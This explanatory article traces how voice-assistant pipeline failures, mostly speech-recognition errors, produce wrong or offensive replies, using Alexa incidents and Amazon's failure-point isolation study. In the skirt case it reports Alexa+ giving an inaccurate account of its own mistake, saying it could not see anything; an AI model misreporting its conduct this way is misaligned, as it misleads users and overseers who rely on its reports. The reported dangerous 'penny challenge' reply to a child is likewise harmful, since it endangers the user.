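# How speech recognition errors lead voice assistants to wrong or offensive replies

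## How a voice assistant turns speech into a reply

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests and answers aloud. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, whose successor on home speakers is Gemini for Home. Most assistants work in steps. First, automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the recorded speech into text, called the transcript. Later steps use the transcript to determine what the user wants and then choose or write a reply. These steps usually have no access to the recording, and the transcript does not show which words are wrong, so a recognition error may lead the assistant to play the wrong song, give a false answer or say something offensive.

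### From wake word to spoken answer

Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues (2022), in *FPI*, a paper mostly by Amazon engineers on tracing failures, set out the steps that assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant share. Suppose a child asks a speaker to play the lullaby "Wynken, Blynken and Nod". If every step works, the request travels like this:

| Step | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
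| Wake-word detection | Continuous sound from the microphone | The audio of the request |
| Speech recognition | That audio | "play wynken blynken and nod" |
| Intent classification | The transcript | Topic: music. Intent: play a song |
| Slot filling | The transcript and the intent | Song title: "wynken blynken and nod" |
| Entity resolution | The song title | The catalogue entry for one recording |
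| Response selection | The intent, the recording and any rival candidates | A command to start the music and a sentence to speak |
| Speech output | The sentence | Audio from the loudspeaker |

The wake-word detector runs all the time and decides whether someone has said the wake word. A false wake occurs when the detector wrongly decides that someone has. The device then starts listening, and the later steps treat a scrap of television or conversation as a request. The device also has to decide when the user has finished speaking, which engineers call endpointing. *Revisiting the Boundary between ASR and NLU* (Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür, 2022) describes a user who must choose between 5 and 7 and answers "oh", pauses, then says "7". If the recognizer stops at the pause, the later steps get only "oh".

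An intent is the type of request the assistant infers from the user's words, and a slot is a detail needed to carry it out, such as a song title. In Khaziev and colleagues' design, one classifier picks a broad topic, then another picks the intent. A misrecognized word can therefore send a request to the wrong topic before the system looks for a song title.

Entity resolution then matches the slot's text to an item in a catalogue of songs, contacts or household devices. Many matchers tolerate odd spellings, which helps if the transcript reads "winking blinking and nod" instead of "Wynken, Blynken, and Nod". Because of this tolerance, they can also match a badly garbled title to the wrong recording, possibly an explicit one, and no later step checks that recording against what the child said.

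In response selection, several subsystems may offer a reply or an action, and a ranking model usually picks the one with the highest score. Speech output then reads the chosen reply aloud. Replies often repeat the slot's text. In an example from Khaziev and colleagues, a user says "Open the garage door", the transcript reads "garbage door", and the assistant apologizes for not finding a door named "garbage". If a recognition error put an obscenity in the slot, the assistant could repeat it in the same way unless a filter caught it.

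### How the recognizer chooses words

A recording rarely fits only one string of words. "Wynken, Blynken" and "winking, blinking" sound almost alike, so the recognizer needs some further ground for preferring one. The classical method gets it from Bayes' rule. Write A for the audio and W for a candidate sequence of words. The recognizer searches for the W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

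The first factor is the probability of this sound if someone said W, which an acoustic model estimates. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all, which a language model estimates from counts or patterns in large collections of text and past requests.

Suppose the child's recording fits the true title four times as well as it fits "winking blinking and nod", but the language model gives the everyday words a hundred times the probability. The recognizer then favours the everyday words by 100 to 4, or 25 to 1, even though the title matches the sound better. This is why recognizers replace rare names with more common words. Doing so makes sense on average, because most people who seem to have said a common word did say it, but it fails when the meaning of a request depends on one unusual word.

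Children face this problem for two reasons. The names in their songs and stories are rare in the text that language models learn from. Their voices are also higher and less regular than the adult voices in most training recordings, so the acoustic model distinguishes less clearly between the candidates. If the true title's advantage in the example drops from 4 to 1.5, the odds favor the everyday words by about 67 to 1.

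Many newer recognizers use a single neural network that estimates P(W | A), the probability of the words given the sound, without splitting it into two factors. These recognizers are still biased toward common wording, because the network learns from transcripts full of it and engineers often add a separate language model's score to the network's.

One remedy is to raise P(W) for words a particular user is likely to say. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, lists contact names, tastes in music and the names of household accessories among the data a device may send to Apple to improve recognition. This information helps with a cousin's unusual surname but probably does little for a lullaby the family has never played.

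### N-best lists and confidence scores

The recognizer scores many candidate transcriptions and can output a ranked list of the most probable ones, called an N-best list. It can also attach a confidence score, which estimates how likely its output is to be correct.

Suppose that in the lullaby example the recognizer gives "play winking blinking and nod" a probability of 0.80 and the true title 0.032, which keeps the ratio of 25 to 1. Suppose also that the music catalogue lists the song only under its true title, and that people ask for missing titles a hundred times less often than for titles in the catalogue. A step that receives both candidates can multiply 0.80 by 0.01 to get 0.008, against 0.032 for the true title, which makes the true title four times as likely. A step that receives only the top transcript cannot make this comparison. It has to search for a title that does not exist,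 and it will find the right song only if the catalogue matcher tolerates the difference in wording.

Traditionally, though, the recognizer passes on only its top transcript. Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür point out that most language-understanding models accept a single string of text, so they can't use the recognizer's uncertainty. They report that Google's cloud recognizer turned "stair light on" into "sterilite on". Sterilite is a brand of plastic storage boxes, and nothing in that transcript suggests a lamp. If "stair light on" was second or third in the recognizer's list of possible transcripts, a home-control step that received the list could have matched it to a device in the house.

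In 2020, Faruqui and a colleague proposed a method for Google Home that searches the lower-ranked transcripts in the N-best list when the assistant cannot interpret the top one. It picks a transcript that makes sense and asks the user to confirm it. If the user accepts, the correction becomes a training example for the recognizer. The method does not catch a wrong transcript that happens to form a sensible request.

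The list's entries are often nearly identical, and the correct transcription may not be among them. Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür suggest that a lattice, a graph that stores many alternatives compactly, might carry more information.

Confidence scores hold information that the transcript lacks. Khaziev and colleagues trained a model to find the step at which a request went wrong, and measured it by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Using only the dialogue's text, the model scored 40.3 on recognition errors. Adding the recognizer's logged features, including confidence scores, raised this to 49.4, which is still far from reliable detection. A confidence score comes from the same recognizer that made the mistake, and a recognizer strongly biased toward common phrases can assign a high score even when it gets a rare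 phrase wrong.

A transcript also omits what the speaker expressed through timing and tone. Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür contrast "no… don't stop" with "no don't… stop", which use the same three words but have opposite meanings. An N-best list does not help here because the words in the top transcript are already correct.

### Why small errors have large effects

A system is brittle when a small change in its input produces a large change in its output. In the garage door example, the assistant is brittle to one recognition error but not to another. Khaziev and colleagues give a second version of the request in which the recognizer drops "the" and outputs "open garage door", and the door still opens. This transcript and the one with "garbage" each have one mistake in four words, so word error rate, the usual measure of recognition quality, is 25 percent for both. Only "garbage" is a fatal transcription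 error, one that makes the reply or action wrong, because the later steps interpreted the request correctly without "the".

Part of the cause is that classifiers make all-or-nothing choices. If an intent classifier rates two intents almost equally, one changed word can switch the whole request from one to the other. The larger cause is that developers train each model in the chain on cleaner input than it receives in use. They train recognizers largely on clear speech, but customers speak to them from across noisy kitchens. According to Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür, the data sets for semantic parsing, the task of turning a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, contain no recognition errors, marked pauses or false starts. Data like this doesn't include "sterilite on" as a request for light, so a model trained on it responds almost arbitrarily to such input. The next model then receives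 that wrong output, which is unlike its own training data.

Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür call the effect of recognition errors on question answering "devastating" in two data sets, Spoken-SQuAD and Spoken-CoQA. However, both sets use synthesized speech, and the text of Spoken-SQuAD came from CMU Sphinx, an older open-source recognizer. The result is better evidence that question answering is sensitive to recognition errors than of how often a current product will fail.

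### Three designs

The table shows the steps of the oldest of the three designs now in use, which combines a speech recognizer with an intent classifier. Its replies come mostly from templates and fixed services, which limits what the assistant can say. Engineers can inspect the output of each step separately.

The second design keeps the recognizer but gives the transcript to a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue and answer text. The LLM does most of the work between transcript and reply. For the lullaby, it might produce a call to a music service with the title as an argument, which supplies the intent and slot together. The service still has to match the title to a recording. An LLM is more likely than a small classifier to guess from context that "winking blinking and nod" is a lullaby. But when the transcript is wrong, it can also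 write a fluent, detailed answer to a question the user didn't ask. Amazon acknowledges, in explaining how it engineered its newer assistant Alexa+, that LLMs often answer the same question differently and sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were facts. The same faulty transcript can therefore lead to a harmless reply one time and a bad one another time.

In both of these designs, called cascades, a recognizer passes text to a separate classifier or language model. The third design, the speech LLM, takes in audio directly. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes two families of these models, one that answers in text and one that answers in speech. Commonly, an encoder turns the audio into numerical features, a projector converts these into a form the LLM accepts, and the LLM generates the answer, with an added speech generator for spoken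 answers. Other models turn speech into discrete tokens, units used like words, and predict spoken output one token at a time.

A speech LLM can in principle use pauses and tone, and it doesn't rely on a single transcript to produce its answer. It can still mistake one word for another, and there may then be no transcript in which an engineer could find the mistake. In 2022, Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür raised this objection to earlier systems that went straight from speech to meaning. They wrote that these systems did well on benchmarks but needed a great deal of training data and were hard to debug. Whether today's speech LLMs handle noise better than cascades has to be measured.

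### What Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri use

By December 2026 Amazon, Google and Apple had all announced assistants that rely on LLMs, though these assistants may still use older classifiers for simple tasks such as setting timers. It is less clear whether the LLM receives a transcript or the audio itself.

Amazon presented Alexa+ in February 2025. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the company's head of devices conceded at the event that the existing Alexa too often mishears and misunderstands its users. Amazon describes the new architecture as a routing system that sends each request to whichever model suits it, including Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's Claude, with LLMs that can call several outside services in a row. Amazon does not mention speech recognition in that account, but it announced a new "conversational speech recognition (CSR) engine using large models" in what appears to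 be an older post about generative AI in Alexa. A separate recognition engine suggests that Alexa+ is most likely a cascade, in which a speech recognizer passes text to an LLM. This is an inference, because Amazon does not say in the launch account whether Alexa+ uses that engine.

It is less clear how Google's assistant processes speech. *Gemini for Home* (Kattukaran, 2025) announced a new voice assistant for the home in August 2025, and *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) introduced the first speaker designed for it in June 2026. Gemini models can accept audio as well as text, so the name alone does not show whether the assistant uses a separate speech recognizer. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* advises Android users to update a component named Speech Recognition and Synthesis before they set up the assistant. This suggests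 that the phone uses a separate recognizer, but it does not show how the speaker handles spoken requests. The design of the assistant's speech input is best treated as unknown, and it may also be changing. *Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* (Morgan, 2026) reported new updates to both the assistant and the speaker on 30 November 2026, so any test of Gemini for Home should state its date.

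Siri's older design seems to start with a speech recognizer, since Apple stores transcripts of Siri requests and processes the audio on the device or on its servers, according to its privacy document of February 2026. In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version due as a public beta later in the year. It runs on a new family of five Apple Foundation Models, which Apple built with Google. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that a layer called the system orchestrator coordinates the flow of data among a search index, the screen's contents and the tools that act inside apps.

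One of the five models, AFM 3 Core Advanced, runs on the device and handles more than text. Apple credits it with Siri's new voices and with better dictation. Human judges preferred its dictation overall in 44.7 percent of comparisons and the previous system's in 17.6 percent. But dictation is separate from making a request to Siri, and Apple does not say in its description of the models whether a spoken request reaches the answering model as audio or as a transcript. Siri AI could therefore be a cascade, a speech LLM or a mixture of the two.

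The model that processes speech may differ between phones. Apple offers Siri AI on the iPhone 15 Pro and every iPhone 16, but limits AFM 3 Core Advanced to newer hardware such as the iPhone 17 Pro. An iPhone 16 must therefore process speech with a different model than an iPhone 17 Pro, so a recognition failure on one may not recur on the other.

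## Finding the stage that caused a bad reply

An assistant may say something offensive because of a speech recognition error, a false wake, a wrong intent, a bad match in the catalogue or a badly chosen answer. These failures can sound the same to listeners, who tend to assume that the assistant misheard them. Each calls for a different repair, so anyone who investigates a failure has to find out where it began. Better speech recognition, for example, does nothing for an assistant that transcribes a question perfectly and then reads out a dangerous answer.

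### The first-failing-stage rule

The investigator starts by writing down five things:

1. the words the user spoke, as a careful human listener hears them
2. the transcript
3. the intent
4. the matched item, such as a song, a contact or a device
5. the reply or action

Then the investigator reads down the list to the first entry that does not follow from the one above it. The step that produced that entry is at fault. If nobody addressed the device, the wake-word detector is at fault.

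Suppose a child asks for "Wynken, Blynken and Nod" and the smart speaker plays an explicit song. If the transcript has the right title and the intent is to play a song, entity resolution failed. If the transcript already contains an obscenity, recognition failed, and entity resolution returned a reasonable match for the text it received.

When several steps had gone wrong, the annotators who labelled requests for Khaziev and colleagues marked only the first, counting from wake-word detection to the choice of a reply. They ignored an early error if it didn't spoil the result, such as a dropped "the" in a request that still opened the garage door. They also didn't count a disappointing reply as a failure if the assistant was working as designed, as when a user says "make me a sandwich" and it answers that it doesn't know how.

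The surest way to confirm that a stage caused a bad reply is to correct its output by hand and rerun the later stages. If the reply is now right, that stage caused the failure. If the reply is still bad, a later stage also has a fault. Khaziev and colleagues acknowledge that the point of failure can be ambiguous without such reruns.

Outsiders cannot rerun a commercial assistant from an intermediate stage, so they depend on evidence left by the incident. They therefore need to mark each entry as documented or inferred. An entry is documented if it rests on a recording, a log or a screenshot. A company's specific account of its own logs also counts, but it is weaker evidence because nobody outside can check it and the company has a reputation to protect. An entry is inferred if the investigator worked it out backwards from the reply. Such inferences can easily be wrong. For example, an obscene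 reply makes an obscene transcript look likely, but the obscenity may have come from a title in the catalogue.

### "Play Digger, Digger"

In late December 2016 a YouTube user posted a video of a toddler asking the family's Echo Dot, a small Alexa speaker, to "play Digger, Digger". According to HuffPost Australia's *Kid Asks A Digital Assistant For A Song, Gets Porn In Response* (2017), Alexa could not find the song at first. On the third try it said, "You want to hear a station for porn detected", then recited a string of explicit terms while the parents shouted at it to stop.

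| Entry | Best available account | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | "Play Digger, Digger" | On the video, but hard to make out |
| Transcript | None in the press accounts | Unknown |
| Intent | Play music, probably a station | Inferred from the reply |
| Matched item | A comedy ringtone with a vulgar title | Inferred from the reply |
| Reply | A question that repeats explicit words | Documented by the video |

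Uproxx's *Things Go Horribly Wrong When Alexa Misunderstands A Toddler’s Innocent Request* could not tell what the boy said and passed on a Reddit user's suggestion that it was "Tigger Tigger". Consumerist's *Alexa Has Very Explicit Response To Toddler’s Seemingly Innocent Song Request* (2016) traced Alexa's reply to a 27-second track on an album called "Ultimate Comedy Ringtones: Vol. 2", in which a man's voice warns that the phone holds too much pornography to take an incoming call. Consumerist could not say why the request led to that track, and it left open the possibility that adults had staged the scene.

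The recognizer's transcript does not seem to be public. HuffPost Australia, Consumerist and Uproxx do not print it, and Amazon's statement does not include a cause. Complex (2016) quotes Amazon as saying that it had fixed the issue, was building further restrictions and had apologized to the customer.

Without the transcript, there are two possible explanations. The recognizer may have turned the toddler's speech into something obscene, which was then correctly matched to a title in the catalogue. Or it may have produced "digger digger", or harmless nonsense close to it, and a matcher that tolerates odd spellings may have picked the ringtone. Most of the explicit phrases in the reply sound nothing like "digger digger", so they probably came from the track's title and not from the transcript, but this doesn't explain why the search returned that title.

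A catalogue search normally returns the same result for the same text, so the third transcript probably differed from those of the two failed attempts. If the boy said the same thing each time, the recognizer got at least one attempt wrong. But it may have transcribed the third correctly, and the matcher may then have picked the wrong track. An error in either recognition or entity resolution could explain the reply, and the published evidence doesn't show which occurred. Amazon's restrictions don't help to decide, because a block on explicit items works whichever step went wrong.

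### The conversation sent to a contact

In the second case Amazon described the misheard steps itself. In May 2018 a woman near Portland, Oregon, who gave only the name Danielle, told the television station KIRO 7 that one of her husband's employees had received recordings of talk inside their home. Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation*, reprinted Amazon's explanation, which runs as follows:

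1. A word in a background conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke up.
2. The device took the talk that followed as a request to send a message, and asked aloud to whom.
3. It took more of the talk as a name in the customer's contact list, and asked aloud whether that name was right.
4. It took still more of the talk as "right", and the message went out.

The first failure was the false wake. Nobody had made a request, so none of the later steps should have run. Under the rule, this counts as a wake-word error, even though the device then misinterpreted speech three more times.

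The single label is correct but incomplete. Amazon had built two spoken questions into the process, and such questions are supposed to stop this kind of mistake. Both failed because the same conversation that triggered the device also supplied the answers. Suppose background talk causes an error at each of the four points once in a hundred times. If the errors were independent, all four would occur together once in 100 million times. But people who haven't noticed that the device is listening are likely to miss its questions too and keep talking, so each new question gets some sort of answer. The errors are therefore not independent, and the chance of all four occurring together is higher than this calculation suggests. Amazon called the event "very, very rare" without giving a figure.

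The evidence in Danielle's case is much better than in the toddler's. Danielle said an Amazon engineer told her the team had gone through her logs and found what she had described, according to Fortune (2018). But Amazon did not publish the logs or say which words the device had misheard. It said the conversation "was heard as" a request to send a message, which could mean either that the recognizer transcribed "send message" or that the intent classifier inferred the wrong intent from other words. Amazon's account documents the false wake and three later misinterpretations but does not establish that all three were recognition errors.

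### The question about a skirt

The third case involves the newer, LLM-based Alexa+. In February 2026 Christy Hosterman, a mother of two in Texas, warned other parents on Facebook about what Alexa had said to her four-year-old daughter. WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* (2026) gives the fullest account. The girl asked for a silly story, then began telling her own about a princess. Alexa interrupted to say it would love to see what she was wearing. When the girl said she had a skirt on, Alexa offered to look at it. It then told her that the feature "isn't quite ready for kids", according to Daily Dot's *Mom Tosses Amazon Alexa After It Made A 'Scary' Request Of Her Toddler*.

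Amazon said Alexa "misunderstood a request" and tried to launch Show and Tell, a feature that describes what a device's camera sees when a customer asks a question such as "Alexa, what am I holding?" Amazon said the camera never turned on, because a child profile was in use and the feature is disabled for children.

This explanation accounts for the odd wording, since a camera feature would naturally offer to look at something, but it does not establish a transcription error. The recognizer may have mistranscribed part of the story as a request for the camera. Or the transcript may have been accurate, and the language model may have misinterpreted a remark in the story, perhaps about the princess's dress, as a request to look at clothes. Amazon's phrases "misunderstood" and "feature misfire" could describe either error, and Amazon did not name any misheard words. The screenshots include the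 girl's reply about her skirt, but the failure had already begun by then. Telling the two errors apart would require the transcript of the princess story just before the interruption, which neither WBBJ nor the Daily Dot quotes.

The earliest documented error is in the intent, because the assistant tried to start Show and Tell when the girl was telling a story. It is unknown whether the transcript was already wrong.

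The second fault was that the check for a child profile stopped the camera only after the assistant had spoken two sentences unsuitable for a child. Amazon's repair deals with this fault. When a child profile is in use and the assistant detects a request for the feature, it will now reply that the feature is unavailable, so another mistaken launch would not produce an alarming reply. Developers can repair a later stage than the one that failed first, and here that was probably quicker.

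The case also shows how easily evidence can be disputed. Hosterman said that when she turned the device back on, the conversation on the screen had changed. The Daily Dot reports that the new version contained an extra line in which Alexa offered to look at the girl's pants. Amazon replied that its employees cannot edit transcripts of Alexa's responses, and that the text on an Echo Show's screen appears progressively and may update as the conversation is finalized. Hosterman's Facebook post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Mom accuses Amazon’s Alexa of asking her 4-year-old daughter what she was wearing*, mentions a question about pants. Alexa may have spoken the line before the screen showed it, but this is a guess, because the reports do not say whether Hosterman wrote the post before or after she saw the changed text.

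An investigator should photograph the screen immediately and then save the recording. Amazon says customers can use its privacy dashboard to listen to what Alexa heard and to read earlier chats. These records supply the audio, the transcript and the reply. Amazon does not mention records of the intent or the matched item.

Two other statements in the press deserve little weight. Dave Hatter, a technology expert the station interviewed, suspected that a human predator had taken over the conversation. Amazon called this "functionally impossible", and nobody has produced a log or recording that supports it. The other statement came from Alexa, which apologized when Hosterman confronted it and said that it could not see anything. A language model generates an apology in the same way as any other reply, usually without access to the logs of the steps that failed, so its account of its own mistake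 cannot replace those logs. Alexa's statement also fits poorly with Amazon's description of a feature that uses the camera.

### A failure with no mishearing

The "penny challenge" of December 2021 made similar headlines but had a quite different cause. A ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and it told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a coin to the exposed prongs (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous 'challenge' to child*, 2021). Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, heard it and intervened.

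Livdahl posted a screenshot of the device's history that shows the request as "tell me a challenge to do". This transcript matches the reported request, and the assistant correctly treated it as a request for a challenge. The reply opened with "Here's something I found on the web", according to Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl*. SiliconANGLE reports that the reply came from an article warning readers about such challenges. The assistant repeated the article's description of the stunt but left out the warning.

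The reply, the last entry on the list, is thus the first wrong one. The assistant would have given the same dangerous advice even with a perfect recognizer, so an engineer who filed this case under "Alexa misunderstood a child" would look for the fault in the wrong place. Amazon said that it had fixed the error, and Livdahl found within about a day that the assistant had changed its behavior.

### What incident databases can show

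Much of the public evidence about such failures is in incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI systems. The toddler's request is incident 55 in the AI Incident Database, under the title *Alexa Plays Pornography Instead of Kids Song*. The entry gathers 16 press reports, but they all describe the same video, so the later ones add little to the first. The entry's classifications, such as "robustness" for the nature of the problem and "exposure to toxic content" for the risk, don't identify the step that failed.

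The entry's summary, which says the Echo Dot "started to play pornographic results", is less precise than the evidence. In the reply that HuffPost Australia quotes, Alexa asked whether the boy wanted to hear a station and read out its explicit name. The difference may hardly matter to a family in the room, but it matters to an engineer because a filter on what the device plays would not have stopped it from speaking a title aloud.

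Collected reports can also repeat each other's mistakes. An article from the technology site Verdict, filed under incident 55 in the AI Incident Database, states as fact that Alexa misheard the toddler, although the transcript is missing. The same article says a San Diego news anchor set off a "shopping spree" by Alexa devices across the state by repeating a child's order on air. Snopes (2017), a fact-checking site, found no confirmation that a wave of unwanted dollhouse orders had followed the broadcast, and pointed out that viewers would still have had to answer "yes" when Alexa asked them to confirm a purchase.

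The newest case, involving Hosterman's daughter, has an entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gathers news of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and rationale. *Amazon Alexa Makes Inappropriate Comments to Child, Prompting Parental Outrage* (2026) attributes the event to a "malfunction or misinterpretation", which could describe a fault at nearly any stage of the assistant. It also counts a privacy violation among the harms, which goes further than the known facts, since Amazon said the camera never turned on.

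These records are good evidence for the narrower claim that a given kind of failure has happened at least once in a real home. That is enough to refute a claim that an assistant's safeguards make that kind of failure impossible. The records also give testers realistic requests to try. For example, a team building a music assistant can play it the toddler's request in many children's voices and check the replies.

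Counting entries in the AI Incident Database doesn't show how often voice assistants fail. The number of cases that reach the press is roughly the number of failures multiplied by the chance that any one of them becomes news. One published case could come from a single failure that was certain to attract attention, or just as easily from 10,000 failures that each had a one in 10,000 chance of being filmed, posted and picked up by a reporter. The chance of publicity also varies widely. Two of the articles in entry 55 put the video's audience at 1.2 million and, some days later, more than 7 million, while a video of a speaker playing the wrong lullaby would probably attract almost none. The database also groups similar cases as "variants" under the first one reported, so many failures can share an entry. Estimating how often an assistant gives offensive replies requires a sample of requests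 chosen before anyone knows how they turned out.

### How Amazon automated the search

A company that runs an assistant has the logs that journalists lack, but too many to read. In 2022, Khaziev and colleagues built a model that applies the first-failing-stage rule automatically, a task they called failure point isolation (FPI). Their model covered the assistant from the wake word to the reply, whereas earlier systems traced errors only within language understanding.

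They began with about 11.5 million de-identified requests in eight languages. Annotators marked each request as correct or incorrect and gave every incorrect one a single error type:

- **False wake:** the device responded to speech or noise not meant for it.
- **ASR:** the transcript was wrong.
- **Language understanding:** the topic or the intent was wrong.
- **Entity:** the system picked out or matched the wrong item.
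- **Result:** every earlier step succeeded, but the system took the wrong action.

Under this scheme, Danielle's case would be a false wake, the penny challenge would be a result error, and the toddler's case would be an ASR or entity error. The sample mixed random requests with requests the team had targeted, and the paper does not give the number in each class, so an outside reader cannot work out from these millions of labels how often Alexa fails.

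For testing, the team labelled about 58,000 further sessions more carefully. Annotators and a group of machine learning models separately labelled each request, and a highly trained annotator decided whenever they disagreed. The team called this the "golden" set and kept it out of training.

The FPI model has no access to the audio, so it cannot check the transcript against what the user said and has to infer a recognition error from the traces it leaves. The table shows how the model's scores rose as the team gave it more information. The scores are F1, out of 100, and the average covers the five error types and the class of correct requests.

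| What the model receives | ASR errors | Average of six classes |
|---|---|---|
| The request's text | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| Adding the assistant's reply | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| Adding the previous and next turns | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Adding logged data from all steps | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| Best version, with extra training of its language model | 55.1 | 53.5 |

The figure in the first row is low because a wrong transcript often looks like a sensible request. The reply helps because it shows how the assistant interpreted the transcript. For example, an apology for not finding a door named "garbage" strongly suggests a recognition error. The neighboring turns help because a user who gets the wrong song, for instance, will often rephrase the request, and the second version shows what the first should have been. Since the model needs the next turn, it can diagnose a failure only after the user has experienced it.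 The team ran it on finished sessions, where speed did not matter.

Logged data from each step improved detection of that step's own errors, but by very different amounts. Data from the wake-word detector alone roughly doubled the score for false wakes, from 16.1 to 33.3. Data from the step that produces the reply raised the score for result errors only from 48.4 to 48.7, but raised the score for entity errors from 15.5 to 22.9. Logs from all the steps together gave a higher average score than logs from any single step, which is a good reason to keep them all. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, because each score comes from a single training run and another run might have shifted it by a point or two.

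### Reading the F1 scores

F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real errors found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Khaziev and colleagues report an F1 of 55.1 for ASR errors but not the precision and recall behind it, so a reader cannot tell how often their model misses these errors or how often it wrongly attributes a failure to the recognizer. Models that differ in both respects can have the same F1. Suppose a batch of requests contains 100 recognition errors. A model that flags 60 requests and is right about 44 has a precision of 73 percent, a recall of 44 percent and an F1 of 55. A model that flags 100 and is right about 55 has the same F1, with precision and recall both at 55 percent. The second model misses 45 errors instead of 56, but it raises 45 false alarms instead of 16.

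They compared the model with a single annotator without expert training, and the summary of that comparison, "92.2% of human performance", is easy to misread. It does not mean that the model labels 92.2 percent of requests correctly. The team divided the model's F1 by the annotator's in each class:

| Class | Model | Single annotator | Model as % of annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False wake | 40.9 | 57.4 | 71.2 |
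| ASR | 55.1 | 61.5 | 89.6 |
| Entity | 30.4 | 33.8 | 89.9 |
| Language understanding | 42.5 | 44.0 | 96.7 |
| Result | 57.8 | 56.1 | 103.1 |
| Correct | 94.1 | 91.6 | 102.7 |

The six ratios have a mean of 92.2%. This mean gives equal weight to every class, including correct requests, where both the model and the annotator score above 90. Without that class, the mean falls to 90.1%. The average F1 over the five kinds of error is more informative, at 45.3 for the model and 50.6 for the annotator.

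The annotator, a professional, scored only 61.5 on recognition errors and 33.8 on entity errors. An entity error is hard to confirm without searching the music catalogue or contact list that the assistant used, and the boundaries between stages are often unclear. The model came fairly close to the annotator's scores, but those scores set a low standard. Khaziev and colleagues write of "achieving human parity" in their conclusion. Their figures support this for result errors and correct requests, but not for false wakes or recognition errors.

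The model's scores are too low for its label to settle the cause of a single complaint, but the labels are more useful across many requests. If the share of requests the model labels as ASR errors jumps after a software update, engineers know to check speech recognition first, provided the model's own error rate has stayed about the same.

### Assistants built on language models

FPI dates from the generation of assistants before Alexa+. Its five labels depend on each step producing a separate output that an annotator can judge right or wrong. In a cascade with an LLM, the labels for false wakes and recognition errors still apply, because the system has a wake-word detector and produces a transcript. The later labels start to overlap, because one call to a music service supplies both the intent and the slot, and the same model may also write the reply. A speech LLM may not even produce a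 transcript for the annotator to check.

The record of a failure therefore has to change to include the exact text or audio that the model received, the earlier turns of the conversation, each call the model made to an outside service and its result, and any filter that blocked or altered the reply. In Hosterman's case, the most informative item would be the text the model had when it tried to start Show and Tell. If that text matched the girl's words, the recognizer did not cause the failure.

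Correcting the transcript and rerunning the later steps still works, but one rerun is not enough because an LLM can answer the same text differently each time. If the model gives an offensive reply in 30 of 100 runs with the faulty transcript and in 2 of 100 with the corrected one, the recognition error accounts for most of the risk. If the figures were 30 and 27, the language model would be the main problem, and a better recognizer would hardly help. Khaziev and colleagues noted a related limit in their own design, which allowed only one failure point per request. They suggested that future systems should record every error, including those that don't make the request fail.

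## Measuring which transcription errors matter

Engineers usually judge a speech recognizer by its word error rate (WER), which gives every wrong word the same weight. But a voice assistant can still reply correctly despite some wrong words, while others make it fail. A team that wants fewer bad replies therefore needs a second measure that identifies the transcription errors that cause them.

### Word error rate

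To measure WER, a person listens to the recording and writes down what the speaker said, which gives the reference transcript. A program then finds the smallest set of changes that turns the reference into the recognizer's transcript. It counts substitutions (S), where the recognizer wrote a different word, deletions (D), where it left a word out, and insertions (I), where it added one. If the reference has N words,

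WER = (S + D + I) / N

In the garage door example from Khaziev and colleagues, the request has four words, so N is 4.

| Transcript | S | D | I | WER | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open the garbage door" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | The assistant finds no such door |
| "open garage door" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | The door opens |

The scores are equal because the formula has no term for what a word contributes to the request.

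WER also depends on how testers prepare the text. They usually strip punctuation before comparing transcripts, and some also remove "um", word fragments and repeated words. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial recognizers on people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. On the aphasia recordings, OpenAI's Whisper beat Amazon's recognizer when the team cleaned the text lightly, but thorough cleaning reversed their ranking.

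WER also depends on how testers average it. They can pool all the words, which gives long recordings more weight, or compute a WER for each recording and average those. The second method raised Mei and colleagues' figures by 4 to 9 percentage points.

### How many requests a low WER can spoil

Suppose a recognizer gets each word wrong 5 percent of the time and its errors are independent. It transcribes an eight-word request correctly with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so about 34 percent of such requests contain at least one error. The share is 19 percent for four-word requests and 46 percent for twelve-word requests. Some errors are harmless, such as a missing "the", so the share of requests that fail is lower.

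In practice errors are not independent. A loud fan or an unfamiliar accent affects every word of a request, and a recognizer that mishears one word may choose its neighbors to fit the mistake. Errors then cluster, and the same number of errors falls on fewer requests. For eight-word requests at 5 percent WER,

share of requests with an error = (8 × 0.05) / (average number of errors in an affected request)

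If errors are independent, affected requests average about 1.2 errors each, which gives the 34 percent. If they average two errors, the share falls to 20 percent, and if they average four, it falls to 10 percent.

Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen (2025), in *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments*, found that errors clustered strongly in adult speech from recorders that young children wore all day. They trained classifiers to select utterances that Whisper was likely to transcribe well. On the 30 percent of speech they kept, the median WER was 0 percent but the mean was 16 percent. At least half of these utterances therefore had no errors, and the rest must have averaged 32 percent or more. When they transcribed everything, the median rose to 52 percent, so clustering helps little where most of the audio is poor.

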